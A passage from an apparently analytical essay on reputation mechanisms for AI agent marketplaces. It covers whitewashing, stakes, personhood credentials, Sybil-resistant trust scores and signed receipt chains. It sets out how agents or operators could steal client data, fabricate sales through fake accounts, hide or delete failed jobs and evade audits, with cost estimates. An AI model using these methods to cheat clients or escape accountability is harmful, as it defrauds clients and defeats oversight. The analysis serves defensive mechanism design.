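Cutting corners on one repair gains the agent 0.5, so a wait of one period is enough to deter it. But an agent with access to a client's software may be able to do something worse, such as copying payment details and selling them. Suppose a theft earns the agent 5 more than doing that job honestly, which equals the profit on five honest jobs. A wait of five periods would cost the agent 4.30, which is too little to deter the theft, while a wait of six would cost 5.03, which is just enough. An agent that repeatedly stole and then waited six periods, for as long as it lasted, would earn 19.9 in total, compared with 20 for honest work. With a wait of five periods, it would earn 22.6.

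As k approaches zero, even petty cheating becomes profitable. If clients distrust a new name for one period only half the time, losing a good name costs 0.475, less than the 0.5 that the agent saves on one careless repair. At k = 0, the agent can cheat every client and take a new name each time. Rational clients would expect this and stop trusting newcomers, so k = 0 can last only if clients are naive, as some client programs may be. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating a reputation under ERC-8004 at a few cents, so k is effectively close to zero for an agent cheating a program that takes the feedback there at face value.

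Honest newcomers also have to wait. At k = 6 their expected total falls from 20 to 14.7, and clients go without the large repairs that these agents would have done well.

Clients could make the wait shorter but harder. If the agent must do good work on small repairs while it waits, at a cost of 0.5 each, four periods are enough to deter the theft, but an honest newcomer's total falls slightly, to 14.4. In general, dues deter a thief only as much as they burden a newcomer, because the thief's punishment is to start over as one. Requiring work does have one advantage over requiring age, which is that an operator can register spare names and let them age at no cost, but would have to earn or fake a work history for each.

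### Entry fees and names issued only once

A marketplace can charge newcomers a fee in place of dues. In the repair example, a fee of about 5.3 for each new name would deter the theft without any waiting. It also destroys less value, because a fee only transfers money, while waiting loses jobs that nobody gets back.

Finding one fee that suits everybody is difficult. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which players stay for ten periods on average and money matters a hundred times less to the wealthy than to the poor. With the payoffs in their game, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from defecting and returning. A poor player can expect to gain at most 10 from a lifetime in the market, so would never join. Returning the fees to the participants would help those who stay a long time, but it would also tempt people to stay after losing interest, and short-lived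 players would still not recover what they paid.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution lets people commit to a single name. An intermediary issues each person at most one special identifier for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a group of support forums. Ordinary names remain free, but players defect against anyone who uses one. Since nobody can replace a special identifier, the mild rule for permanent names works again. Players can trust newcomers from the first day, and everyone cooperates, apart from mistakes.

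The intermediary doesn't have to know who holds which identifier. With a blind signature, a person sends the intermediary a new identifier in scrambled form, along with proof of their real identity. The intermediary checks that this person has not asked before and signs the scrambled text. The person then removes the scrambling and has a valid signature on an identifier the intermediary has never seen. Timing can still leak some information if a new identifier appears in the market minutes after somebody requested one, so careful users would wait a while before using theirs.

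In a broad arena, a bad record follows its owner to more places, but others can also link activities that the owner wants to keep separate. Friedman and Resnick mention a member of Alcoholics Anonymous who may not want comments made there connected with comments elsewhere. If the arena covers only software repair, however, an operator that robs a client can start again in bookkeeping with a clean record. Such identifiers are now usually called personhood credentials.

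### When a good name is worth cashing in

In Friedman and Resnick's game, a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever its reputation. But a repair agent with a better record gets larger jobs, so it could steal more. Gatta and colleagues model this by making v, the value of the business that clients entrust to an agent, depend on the level of the agent's reputation, F, and its maturity, M, which both run from 0 to 1. In the numerical version, v = √(FM), so an agent with a perfect reputation level but only 1% of the maximum maturity attracts 10% of the maximum business.

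In each period the agent either works honestly or cashes in. Honest work earns a fee f on each unit of business. The agent also chooses how much to spend on quality, and better quality raises F slightly in the next period. If it cashes in, it immediately takes a share θ of the business, pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market, and starts again under a new name that attracts almost no business.

A better reputation makes both honest work and cashing in by stealing more attractive. If reputations change very slowly, each unit of business is worth f/(1 − δ) to an agent that works honestly and collects the fee f indefinitely, and θ to an agent that steals. When θ is greater than f/(1 − δ), the agents with the best reputations have the most reason to steal.

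In the baseline case, f is 6% and θ is 70%. At δ = 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2 per unit, which is more than θ, so a better reputation makes an agent more reliable. At δ = 0.9, they are worth 0.6, which is less than θ, so a better reputation makes it less reliable. With δ = 0.9 and the baseline re-entry cost of 0.05, the switching point is about 45% of the maximum business. An agent with less business than that could not steal enough to justify starting again, but one with more steals and starts again, so clients would be safer with a little-known agent than with a famous one.

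Gatta and colleagues also solve the full model numerically, on a grid of 300 reputation levels by 300 maturity levels. Greater patience and larger stakes generally reduce the number of positions from which cashing in is worthwhile. The formula for slow-changing reputations closely matches the full solution when F and M move 0.1% of the way to their new values each period, but it becomes unreliable as that share rises toward 20%. Temptation may then grow with reputation in some parts of the grid and shrink in others.

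A more surprising finding is that cashing in on a reputation is generally profitable from fewer positions when the thief has to take a new name than when it keeps the old one. Whitewashing, which is supposed to let a thief escape its record, leaves it worse off here because the score reacts so slowly. If each period moves the score 10% of the way toward the latest feedback, a thief with a perfect score drops only to 0.9 after one theft and keeps all of its maturity, so it would keep its name if it had the choice. A marketplace should therefore ensure that one proven theft lowers a score at least to a newcomer's level, however many good jobs came before it.

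### Stakes

The operator can also deposit a stake, which it forfeits if misconduct is proven. In the baseline case, if reputation had no effect, the stake would have to be about 61% of the business entrusted to the agent to make theft unprofitable. When reputation does have an effect, the formula for slow-changing reputations gives a stake of about 8% at δ = 0.9, where the most reputable agents would steal without a stake.

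Locking up money also costs honest agents, because they can't use it in the meantime. If each unit locked up costs a per period, an honest agent loses a/(1 − δ) per unit over its life, while a thief forfeits only the unit itself. At δ = 0.95, the lifetime cost exceeds the forfeit if a is above 5% per period. In that case, raising the stake increases the temptation to steal for agents with a lot of business, although Gatta and colleagues show that, under their assumptions and with slow-changing reputations, it never turns an honest agent into a thief.

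Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work, because they reduce the profit on each unit of business and so give an agent less reason to spend money on attracting more. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft, preferably in an asset that earns interest while locked up or has few other uses.

The stake a busy repair agent needs depends mostly on how quickly clients can prove a theft. Suppose the agent does 1,000 jobs a day, makes a profit of 1 on each, and could steal 5 on each. If proof takes a day, it could rob 1,000 clients before it lost its stake, so the stake would have to be 5,000, or five days' profit. If proof takes 90 days, the stake would have to be 450,000, more than a year's profit. Someone must also have the authority to decide that a theft took place. An entry fee doesn't require anyone to make that decision. Friedman and Resnick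 considered this an important advantage on the internet, where many people distrust central authorities.

### Sellers who leave and names that change hands

These calculations assume that an agent doesn't know when it will leave the market. An operator that plans to retire its repair agent next week has little future profit to lose by cutting corners now.

Sellers on eBay seem to behave somewhat like this. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed a panel of sellers over time. When a seller received its first negative rating, its weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first had and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

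This pattern fits sellers who stop trying once their name has lost its value. It also fits sellers who serve customers badly because they are ill or out of money, and then close. Cabral and Hortacsu note in an earlier version of their paper that sellers who leave may return under a new identity, which would make exit a poor measure of how many bad sellers a market has removed.

A departing seller might behave better if it could sell its name. In the repair market with a six-period wait, an established name is worth 20 to an honest buyer and a new one 14.7, so the buyer would pay up to 5.3 for the established one. A retiring operator that expects this price has a reason to keep its record clean to the end. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, examines whether such a market can keep owners working hard as they approach retirement, and Friedman and Resnick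 cite the model as showing that it can. But Filipovich (2000) found that in several economies with poorly informed buyers, trade in names never improved the outcome and sometimes made it worse.

The main danger is that dishonest operators also want good names. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name and whose customers can't see when it is sold. Names always trade in this market, and no equilibrium has only good firms buying good names. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but better firms still can't set themselves apart by buying better names.

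The repair market shows why price doesn't keep bad buyers out. Someone who plans to use an established name for one theft worth 7 honest jobs, and then start again honestly, would pay up to 7.3 for it, which is 2 more than an honest buyer would.

An agent's identity is easy to sell. ERC-8004 represents each agent as a token that its owner can transfer, and the feedback stays attached to the token. A transfer on a public blockchain is visible, so clients could give less weight to feedback from before the sale. But an owner can also hand over the private key that controls the token, or sell the company that owns the token, and the registry records neither.

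### What the record should attach to

A human seller's name, skill and profits usually belong to one person, but an AI agent's can be separate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions, and a "scaffold" that gives it tools and memory. The agent also has an account under which it trades and an operator that controls it. A record could attach to any of these.

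| Record attaches to | What it helps predict | How an operator can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General ability | Blame the model, which many rivals also use |
| Full software configuration | Quality of the next job | Change one setting and count as new |
| Account | Little, unless the software stays the same | Open another account, or swap the software behind this one |
| Operator | Honesty, and care in choosing software | Trade through another company or person |

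Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation can't work for language-model agents because they have no lasting self for it to attach to. They say reputation needs someone who persists, whose past conduct predicts future conduct, and who suffers from a bad rating. People meet these conditions because they have bodies they can't copy or replace.

An agent built on a language model meets none of them, according to Hu and colleagues. Its operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory while keeping the same name, and anyone can make more copies of it. A single instruction can change its character, which drifts even in ordinary conversation. The model's weights don't change while it is in use, so it learns nothing lasting from punishment. An agent told that it has been jailed for misconduct may write a convincing apology, but the lesson is lost when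 somebody clears its context.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a score for such an agent is worse than useless, because it gives clients false confidence and distracts from the operators, whom governments could regulate. They would replace reputation with controls that act before harm occurs: cryptographic proof of which configuration is running, continuous monitoring, and automatic shutdown when an agent departs from its declared behaviour.

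Part of this argument is convincing, since an account's old ratings may describe software that it no longer runs. But Hu and colleagues go too far when they cite Friedman and Resnick as proof that cooperation collapses when new names are free. In that model, players who stay for 20 periods still achieve 97% of the possible value, provided there is an accurate public history of everyone's actions.

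The claim that punishment can't change an agent's behaviour also matters less if the record is tied to the operator, since an operator with 19 to lose has good reason to replace a dishonest model or rewrite its instructions. Hu and colleagues accept the same reasoning for companies, which also have no bodies. They say corporate reputation works because shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs.

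Hu and colleagues say that holding operators responsible works for today's services, which have identifiable operators. They say it works less well when agents delegate to other agents through long chains, and the person at the end takes the blame for something they could neither understand nor control. It fails for agents with no operator, such as those that other agents created or that keep running after their owners abandon them. They expect the market to move in this direction.

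If it does, clients could still refuse to trust agents without an operator, as Friedman and Resnick's players refuse to trust ordinary names. Hu and colleagues discuss a legal remedy proposed by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run and humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. Every agent would then belong to a legal entity with assets to lose.

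An operator's record is an imprecise guide to an agent's skill, though. A company with an excellent repair agent may launch a terrible bookkeeping agent. It would make sense to keep separate records of the operator's conduct and each configuration's performance. When the configuration changes, clients should discount the old performance record but not the conduct record. Hu and colleagues propose that any change in configuration should reset an agent's reputation. If that reset also erased proven thefts, an operator could whitewash its record by editing one line of the agent's instructions.

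### Operators, persons and deposits compared

Each remedy can deter the theft worth 5 in the repair market, but they burden honest newcomers differently.

| Remedy | What the thief loses | What an honest newcomer bears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-period wait | 5.0 | 5.3 in lost profit | Operators can age spare names |
| Entry fee of 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.3, paid for good | Keeps out people with little money |
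| Stake of 5 | 5.0 | The cost of locking up 5 | Somebody must prove the theft |
| Personhood credential | Up to 19 | Proving that they are a unique person | People can lend or sell theirs |
| Record bound to a named operator | Up to 19 | Loss of anonymity | Operators can form new companies |

Binding the record to a named operator instead of a personhood credential lets a client know whom to sue and see all of the operator's agents as one business. But it excludes people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. An operator can also get a new identity by registering another company, for no more than the registration fee, unless the marketplace finds out who controls each company and links that person's past companies to the same record.

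Personhood credentials protect privacy better, but they suit individuals more than businesses. A firm with 500 employees could collect 500 credentials and run a separate agent under each. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse to lend their real identity for such purposes. That seems plausible if the same identity also gives access to a bank account, but less so if its only use is to get a credential that somebody will pay for. One person may also run a thousand agents, so the credential helps only if they all share one record.

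Which of these a market can require also depends on who runs it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Organisations with common rules can admit only agents with a verified operator. Nobody can enforce that rule in an open environment, but clients can still refuse to deal with agents whose operators they can't identify, or ask those agents for a larger stake.

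A stake can also make up for a weak check on identity. Suppose a determined operator can set up a new company that clients will trust after three periods. Losing the old name then costs the operator 2.7, and a stake of 2.3 is enough to deter the theft. If the marketplace checks owners more carefully, raising the wait to six periods, it doesn't need the stake.

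## Limiting the weight of invented interactions

An operator that can't discard its agent's record can still add good entries to it by buying from its own agent through accounts it secretly controls (Sybil identities). The payments come back to the operator, so each sale costs it only the transaction fee. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the average fee for payments between agents at 1.7 cents. In the earlier market where agents deleted every failure, clients could trust any agent with 11 good entries, so a careless agent could gain their trust by inventing 11 sales for about 19 cents in fees.

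The checks that expose hidden failures don't expose invented successes. If the operator buys from itself, every numbered job has an entry, every buyer leaves a rating, and every rating comes with proof of payment. A stake deters the operator only if somebody can prove that the buyer and seller are the same party. Xiong and colleagues suspect that most reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries belong to coordinated groups of this kind. Designers have therefore looked for scores that give invented entries little weight even when nobody can identify them.

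### Why a copied network defeats a universal score

Many of these designs start from a trust graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from one agent to another shows how much the first trusts the second, for example because it has bought and praised the other's work. A formula then turns the graph into scores. A symmetric score depends only on an agent's position in the graph, not on its name or on who is asking. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, is symmetric.

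Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric score can withstand Sybil identities unless it rates everybody alike. Suppose a careless repair agent ranks below an honest one. Its operator creates a copy of the whole network, with one fake account for each real one and the same links between them. The honest agent's fake counterpart has the same position in the copy as the honest agent has in the original. A symmetric score must therefore rate the two equally, and the operator can sell careless repairs under the counterpart's name.

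The operator may not need to copy a whole market. According to Loiseau's lectures *Network Economics* (2016), which are based on the textbook chapter by Friedman and colleagues, no symmetric score can rule out overtaking a rival in this way, even if the attacker is allowed to add only one identity.

An asymmetric score starts from a particular agent, such as the buyer, and follows links outward. Copying the network then doesn't help the operator, because no link leads from the buyer into the copy. Cheng and Friedman considered scores that give a value to each path from the buyer to a seller and then combine the values. Roughly, such a score resists Sybils if making a path longer never raises its value, adding value to one path never lowers the total, and splitting one path into several never raises the total. Every path to a fake identity first has to reach the attacker through links from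 real agents, so under these conditions none of the attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker could have scored alone.

The attacker may still lower somebody else's score. Suppose a buyer trusts A up to 5 and C up to 3, and A trusts C up to 3. If each agent's score is the total trust that can reach it from the buyer, C has 6 and A has 5. A could open a second account that nobody trusts and move its recommendation of C there. C's score would then fall to 3, below A's. PathRank, which ranks agents by the length of the shortest path from the buyer, prevents this too. Any agent whose shortest path runs through A is already further from the buyer than A, so A has no reason to cut it off. But PathRank ignores how much trust each link carries.

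### How much trust can flow through a link

The score in the last example is a maximum flow. Each link has a capacity, like a pipe, and an agent's score is the most that the buyer could send to it through all the links together. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, this equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would cut the buyer off from the agent.

Suppose a buyer would risk $10 on A's word, and A would risk $4 on B's. B runs a thousand identities, which claim to trust one another with up to $1 million each. Every route from the buyer to any of these identities crosses the link from A to B, so at most $4 of trust can reach them. B can't raise this limit by adding identities or increasing the claims between them. If B bribes A to vouch for it without limit, the limit rises only to $10, the amount the buyer would risk on A's word.

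The limit on the whole group holds only if its members share it. If the buyer calculates a separate score for each identity, each of the thousand gets a score of 4, and a buyer who risked $4 on each could lose $4,000. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out this weakness in ordinary maximum-flow scores. The total stays at $4 only if each purchase uses up capacity on the links behind it, so that $3 spent on one identity leaves $1 for the other 999.

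This protection also disadvantages honest newcomers. A careful repair agent that nobody has hired has no links, so its score is zero, the same as a fake identity's. If B is its only customer, it has to share the $4 with B's thousand identities and may get nothing. It needs a better-connected client to hire it before it has a score, perhaps for a small repair. Newcomers therefore still go through a period of low trust, and its length depends partly on whom they happen to meet.

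A designer can also make trust fade with distance. If it halves with each link beyond B, a chain of fake identities gets scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which total less than 4 however long the chain is. But fake identities linked directly to B would each get 2 unless they also had to share that score. Honest agents several links away from the buyer also lose as much trust as fake ones at the same distance.

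### When agents report on work that nobody else sees

So far the links have been assumed to be known, but in practice somebody has to report them. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) studies groups whose members work for one another without payment, such as people sharing files. Only the two members involved can observe the work done between them, and each may report it to a central service, truthfully or not. When several members ask someone for help, that person helps the one with the highest score. The scores are meant to reflect how much each member has contributed.

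A member who wants help has a reason to exaggerate its contributions or to claim that a rival has taken more than its share. The Drop-Edge mechanism ignores reports from anyone who is currently asking for help, and if two members are both asking, it drops all reports of work between them. It then scores each member who is asking by the maximum flow of work from that member to the helper, minus the flow in the other direction. A member's false reports therefore can't raise its own score or lower a rival's when it is asking for help.

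Drop-Edge still lets a member lie on behalf of others. An attacker can do 10 units of honest work for a helper, then create a thousand identities and report that each has done 10 units of work for it. Because the attacker doesn't ask for help itself, the mechanism counts its reports. Each identity gets a score of 10 and can collect work from the helper, although the attacker did only 10 units in total.

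Seuken and Parkes show that this problem extends beyond Drop-Edge. Under what they call strong transitive trust, a helper who has received enough work from a member will also work for everyone whom that member credits with enough work, however many there are. They call a Sybil attack strongly beneficial if the work it obtains can grow without limit relative to the work the attacker does. No mechanism can provide both strong transitive trust and protection against strongly beneficial attacks if members can't gain from false reports, scores don't depend on names, and members with no reported work don't affect anyone else's score. The helper can't distinguish real contributors from invented ones, so a rule that rewards every real contributor must also reward every invented one.

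A weaker combination is possible. Weak transitive trust requires only that a trusted member can recommend one other member successfully. Seuken and Parkes achieve it by giving each recommender a balance, which the helper reduces whenever it works for somebody that member recommended. In the example, the attacker's identities can collect 10 units before the balance runs out. If the helper works for anyone with a positive score, the attacker can then collect another 10 in its own name, for a total of 20 units in return for the 10 it did. Creating more identities won't increase that total.

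Seuken and Parkes also prove that some gain of this kind is unavoidable as long as recommendations work at all and false reports never pay. Giving up any one of these properties makes the other two possible:

| Design | Can trust pass to others? | Can a false report pay? | What Sybils gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-Edge | Yes, to any number | No | Unlimited work |
| Drop-Edge with a balance for each recommender | Yes, to at least one | No | A limited amount of work |
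| Work for a recommended member also lowers the recommender's score | Yes, to at least one | Yes | Nothing |
| Everyone gets the same score | No | No | Nothing |

The third design stops the attack by counting what members take against those who recommended them, but this gives honest members a reason to hide good work that others did for them. Similarly, in credit networks, someone who vouches for another member promises to cover that member's debts, so vouching for one's own fake identities gains nothing. Seuken and Parkes note that these networks rely on people who already trust one another enough to take that risk, and strangers in an open market lack that trust.

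Results for shared work may not apply directly to ordinary reputation systems. A member who reports that another worked for it also reveals that it received work, which lowers its own standing, whereas a client who praises a repair agent usually loses nothing. The problem of unlimited recommendations also arises in the repair market, but the exact conditions of the theorems may not hold there.

### What counts as the cost of an attack

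An earlier version of the impossibility result depends on how one counts the attacker's work. In *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, Seuken and Parkes (2011) assumed only that a single report from a trusted member could raise an unknown member's score. In their proof, an attacker whom the helper already trusts creates one fake identity and recommends it. Seuken and Parkes classified this attack as strongly beneficial because the fake identity receives some work and the attack requires no work from the attacker.

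Stannat and colleagues redefined an attack's cost to count all the honest work that the attacker and its identities do for others, including the work that first earned the helper's trust. If the attacker did 10 units of work to earn that trust and its identity then obtains 1 unit, the ratio of return to cost is one-tenth instead of infinite. The 2011 proof no longer works under this definition, and Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes agreed.

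The impossibility returns if adding a second identity never lowers the score of the first, a property that Stannat and colleagues call parallel-report responsiveness and find in several existing mechanisms. The attacker can then earn trust once, with a fixed amount of work, and keep adding identities that each obtain work. The 2014 theorem was not affected because it already counted the work done before the attack and allowed the number of identities to grow.

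Stannat and colleagues also give conditions that rule out strongly beneficial attacks, at least when benefit is measured by the scores the identities receive. The most important condition is that identities side by side must share roughly the score that one of them would have received alone. In a chain of identities, the scores must add up to a finite total, as they do when trust halves with each link. They acknowledge that the sharing rule also gives some honest members less than they have earned.

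Even with these conditions, the protection can be weak. An attack that returns 1,000 units of work for each unit invested still counts as resisted, because the ratio is finite. Limiting scores also doesn't always limit losses. In a version of PageRank that starts from one member, no score can exceed 1, so the ratio of scores is always limited. But an attacker can add one identity, create heavy links to and from it, and obtain unlimited work relative to what it contributed.

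The 2011 paper also proposed a mechanism for cases where creating more than a few identities is hard. It recalculates each score with every group of up to K members removed, and uses the lowest result. With K = 2, praise from two clients does not raise a score unless a third confirms it. This might suit people who each have one internet address at home and another at work. For AI agents, whose identities cost cents, K would have to be so large that almost no honest agent would have enough reports.

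*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) offers a more optimistic result. In Christiano's model, members of a community repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another, and a protocol limits the damage that malicious or incompetent members can do. According to Christiano, a user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions per user and doesn't depend on the size of the community. The average loss per interaction therefore approaches zero as users interact more. The guarantee applies to every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system. But the guarantee is about the long run, so an agent that exists for only a few jobs may never benefit from it.

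### Ranking sellers by whom their customers pay

Nobody can delete the record of an agent's payments on a public blockchain, and paying an honest seller costs real money. Ramji and colleagues at Circle Research use these facts to build scores without ratings. Circle issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents use for most of these payments. The data cover 66 million payments over x402 between March and August 2026, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers on 16 blockchains. The payments total only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

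The Anduin system starts from the sellers that a buyer has already paid. It finds other buyers who have paid the same sellers and looks at which new sellers those buyers use. An operator can make payments between its own accounts, paying only the fees. But to connect its fake buyers to a real buyer, it has to spend money at honest sellers that the real buyer uses.

For example, suppose a client has paid a code-testing service $4 and is considering a repair agent that it has never used. A second client has paid the testing service and the repair agent $8 each, and a third has paid them $1 each. Anduin's three algorithms give the repair agent different scores:

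- The maximum-flow score is 4. All the trust has to start from the client's own $4 payment, and the other two clients share it.
- The summation score is 5. It considers the other clients separately and lets each use the full $4, so the second contributes 4 and the third contributes 1.
- The amplified score is 8. It multiplies the client's $4 by the number of other clients, which is two, and lets them draw on the combined $8 in any proportion.

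The more generous scores distinguish better between popular sellers. Under the maximum-flow score, several sellers often reach the same limit, and 78% of the tested buyers saw ties. Under all three scores, an operator that spends m dollars at honest sellers can give its agent a score of at most m, however many fake buyers it creates.

Ramji and colleagues used 90 days of payments up to 21 June 2026 to test how well the scores predicted what buyers did next. The test covered 813 buyers who, in the following 30 days, paid a seller they had not used before. They then simulated attackers who added a seller and any number of fake buyers to the real payment data, and calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given rank.

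| Score | Buyers whose next seller ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 | Cost of a top-25 place with all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers who share a seller with the client | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Amount those buyers spend | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

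The amplified score predicts almost as well as counting buyers who share a seller with the client, and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Reaching first place with all 813 buyers at once costs 20% of the $41,331 they had spent in total. A place in the top 25 costs 1.3% of their spending and is enough to outrank about 93% of the sellers on a typical buyer's list. The largest buyer accounts for almost a third of the total spending, and reaching first place with that buyer alone costs $291, or 2.3% of what it spent.

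An operator might consider this a reasonable price for advertising. It also receives what it buys from the honest sellers. If the operator of a repair agent needs code testing anyway, it could buy that testing through its fake buyers and gain reputation for little more than the fees.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't control any seller that the buyer already uses. An operator with a popular, honest testing service could break this assumption. Its fake buyers would pay both the testing service and the repair agent. The money would stay with the operator, and the repair agent's score would rise for every client of the testing service.

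The accuracy figures measure how well Anduin predicts which seller a buyer will pay, not whether that seller does good work. A payment for a careless repair is still recorded, even if the buyer never returns. Ramji and colleagues tried counting the different days on which a buyer paid a seller, which gives more weight to repeat customers. This raised the amplified score's accuracy to 25.5%. It would also make an attacker wait, since a buyer can't build up 30 days of payments in one afternoon, however much it spends. Ramji and colleagues didn't estimate what that delay would cost an attacker.

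The test reveals little about newcomers. Anduin can't rate sellers for a buyer with no payment history, and a new seller has no score until somebody connected to the buyer pays it. The researchers left out sellers with fewer than two customers, and the 813 buyers were fewer than 1% of those active in the 90 days. Most other active buyers made no further payment in the next month, so the researchers had no payments to predict for them.

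### Limiting the money at risk

*AgentValve*, from researchers at Purdue University, Google and Mysten Labs, describes a protocol that checks individual payments rather than ranking sellers. It blocks a payment if the links between the buyer and the seller can't support it. The protocol builds on Bazaar, an earlier system that limited fraud in online marketplaces in a similar way.

In the earlier example, the buyer trusts A up to $10 and A trusts B up to $4. Suppose the buyer pays $3 to one of B's identities. A program on the blockchain makes the payment and reserves $3 of capacity on each link. Only $1 is now available between A and B, so the buyer can't pay another $3 to a second identity. If the buyer is satisfied or neutral, the program releases the reservation. If the buyer complains, the program permanently removes that capacity from both links, which also reduces how much A can vouch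 for in future.

The program handles payments one at a time. Otherwise, a thousand buyers acting at the same moment could each see that $4 was available and pay it to a different identity before any of them learned of the others. Because the program reserves capacity for each payment, the total amount that honest agents have at risk can never exceed the combined capacity of all links from honest agents to dishonest ones.

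This protects only the payments. A $3 repair that lets the agent copy a client's payment details could cost the client far more than $3. The client also has to notice the problem before it leaves feedback. If it approves a patch on delivery and finds a serious fault three months later, the capacity has long been available to other buyers.

A dishonest buyer can also attack the system by complaining falsely, which destroys capacity between honest agents. To do this, it first needs capacity leading into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying honest sellers and giving them good feedback. Each false complaint uses up some of that capacity. The protocol also limits the length of a route, which caps the damage in proportion to what the attacker has paid honest sellers. If the limit is four links, the attacker can destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest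 agents for each dollar it has paid.

Newcomers enter through agents that are trusted from the start. A new seller pays one of them a fee for its first incoming link, and a new buyer can make its first payments through them. Somebody has to choose these agents, and every limit in the system depends on their honesty. The fee also has to be high enough for the capacity it buys, or an operator could profit by buying links for one fake seller after another.

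The researchers tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions in 2026, with artificial payments and up to 10,000 artificial Sybils. Losses stayed within the calculated limit, as the proofs imply. The experiment doesn't show how much capacity real agents would extend to one another, or how many honest payments the system would block. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is more than most x402 payments are worth. The protocol is therefore better suited to paying for a large software repair than to the one-cent purchases that make up most of the market today.

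## Recording and auditing interactions the agent would hide

An agent can also keep real jobs off its record, and limiting the weight of invented entries doesn't prevent this. Someone other than the agent has to decide which jobs others see. A marketplace can number every job so that a missing one leaves a gap in the sequence, or check randomly chosen jobs. It can also charge agents for each test of their work, so that repeating a test and hiding the failures is unprofitable.

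### Receipts that both sides sign

In *TrustChain* (Otte, de Vos and Pouwelse, 2020), each participant keeps its own numbered chain of receipts, and both parties to a transaction sign its receipt. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026), a draft specification, extends this design and also covers AI agents. Suppose a client hires the repair agent, which already has 40 receipts.

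1. The client's software writes a proposal that describes the job. It gives the proposal the next number in the client's own chain, adds a hash of the client's previous receipt, and signs the result. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the code.
2. The repair agent checks the signature, confirms that the proposal names it as the other party, and stores a copy.
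3. The agent writes an agreement, which becomes number 41 in its own chain. The agreement repeats the job description exactly, cites the number of the client's proposal and includes a hash of the agent's receipt 40. The agent signs it.
4. The client checks that the two descriptions match and stores the agreement.

A later client can ask for the agent's whole chain of receipts. If the agent leaves out receipt 41, the numbers jump from 40 to 42. It can't renumber the later receipts, because the clients in those jobs hold signed copies with the original numbers. It could write a second, harmless receipt 41, but anyone who sees both versions has proof of fraud, and under Iftode's draft that proof reduces the agent's score to zero.

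An agent can still delete receipts from the end of its chain, because doing so leaves no gap in the numbering. Iftode therefore recommends that agents have an outside time-stamping service sign their latest hash every 100 receipts or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. A chain that ends before the last time-stamped receipt is then visibly too short. A repair agent that completes 1,000 jobs a day could still delete up to its last 100 receipts undetected, unless a client from one of those jobs publishes its copy.

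Clients can see from the numbering how many recorded jobs an agent has done, which in the earlier example was nearly as useful as knowing the agent's type. But the draft's formula does a poor job of penalizing gaps. One factor in its trust score is the share of the chain before the first fault. An agent that hides receipt 999 of 1,000 keeps 99.9% of this factor, but would keep only 50% after another 1,000 jobs. Hiding a recent failure therefore barely lowers the score at first, which suits an agent that plans to leave soon. Clients could instead count each gap as a failed job. They would also need to add their own ratings, because the draft's score gives a receipt the same weight whether the job went well or badly.

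Otte and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may refuse to sign a receipt that would hurt it. They suggest avoiding such agents, or splitting a job into small parts so that less depends on each signature. Another remedy is to have the agent sign an opening receipt before it starts work, when it doesn't know whether the job will fail. A second receipt reports the result, and clients treat an opened job with no result as a failure.

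A marketplace can enforce this by having the client deposit the fee in advance and holding it until both receipts exist. Tying entries to payments also keeps out feedback from accounts that never hired the agent. Xiong and colleagues point out that ERC-8004, by contrast, lets any account except those of the agent's owner and operator rate the agent without evidence of a job.

### Records kept by witnesses

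Much of an agent's work has no client to sign for it. For example, the repair agent may say that it tested a patch when nobody else observed the test. Iftode's draft lets an agent log such actions by itself, but the operator holds the signing key and can rewrite every entry made since the last timestamp.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent uses keep the record. When the repair agent calls a testing service, the service signs a receipt for what it observed and publishes it in an append-only log, a public list where people can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the result, and the service encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it. The agent can't forge a receipt without the service's key. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report the position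 of a tag that has no internet connection.

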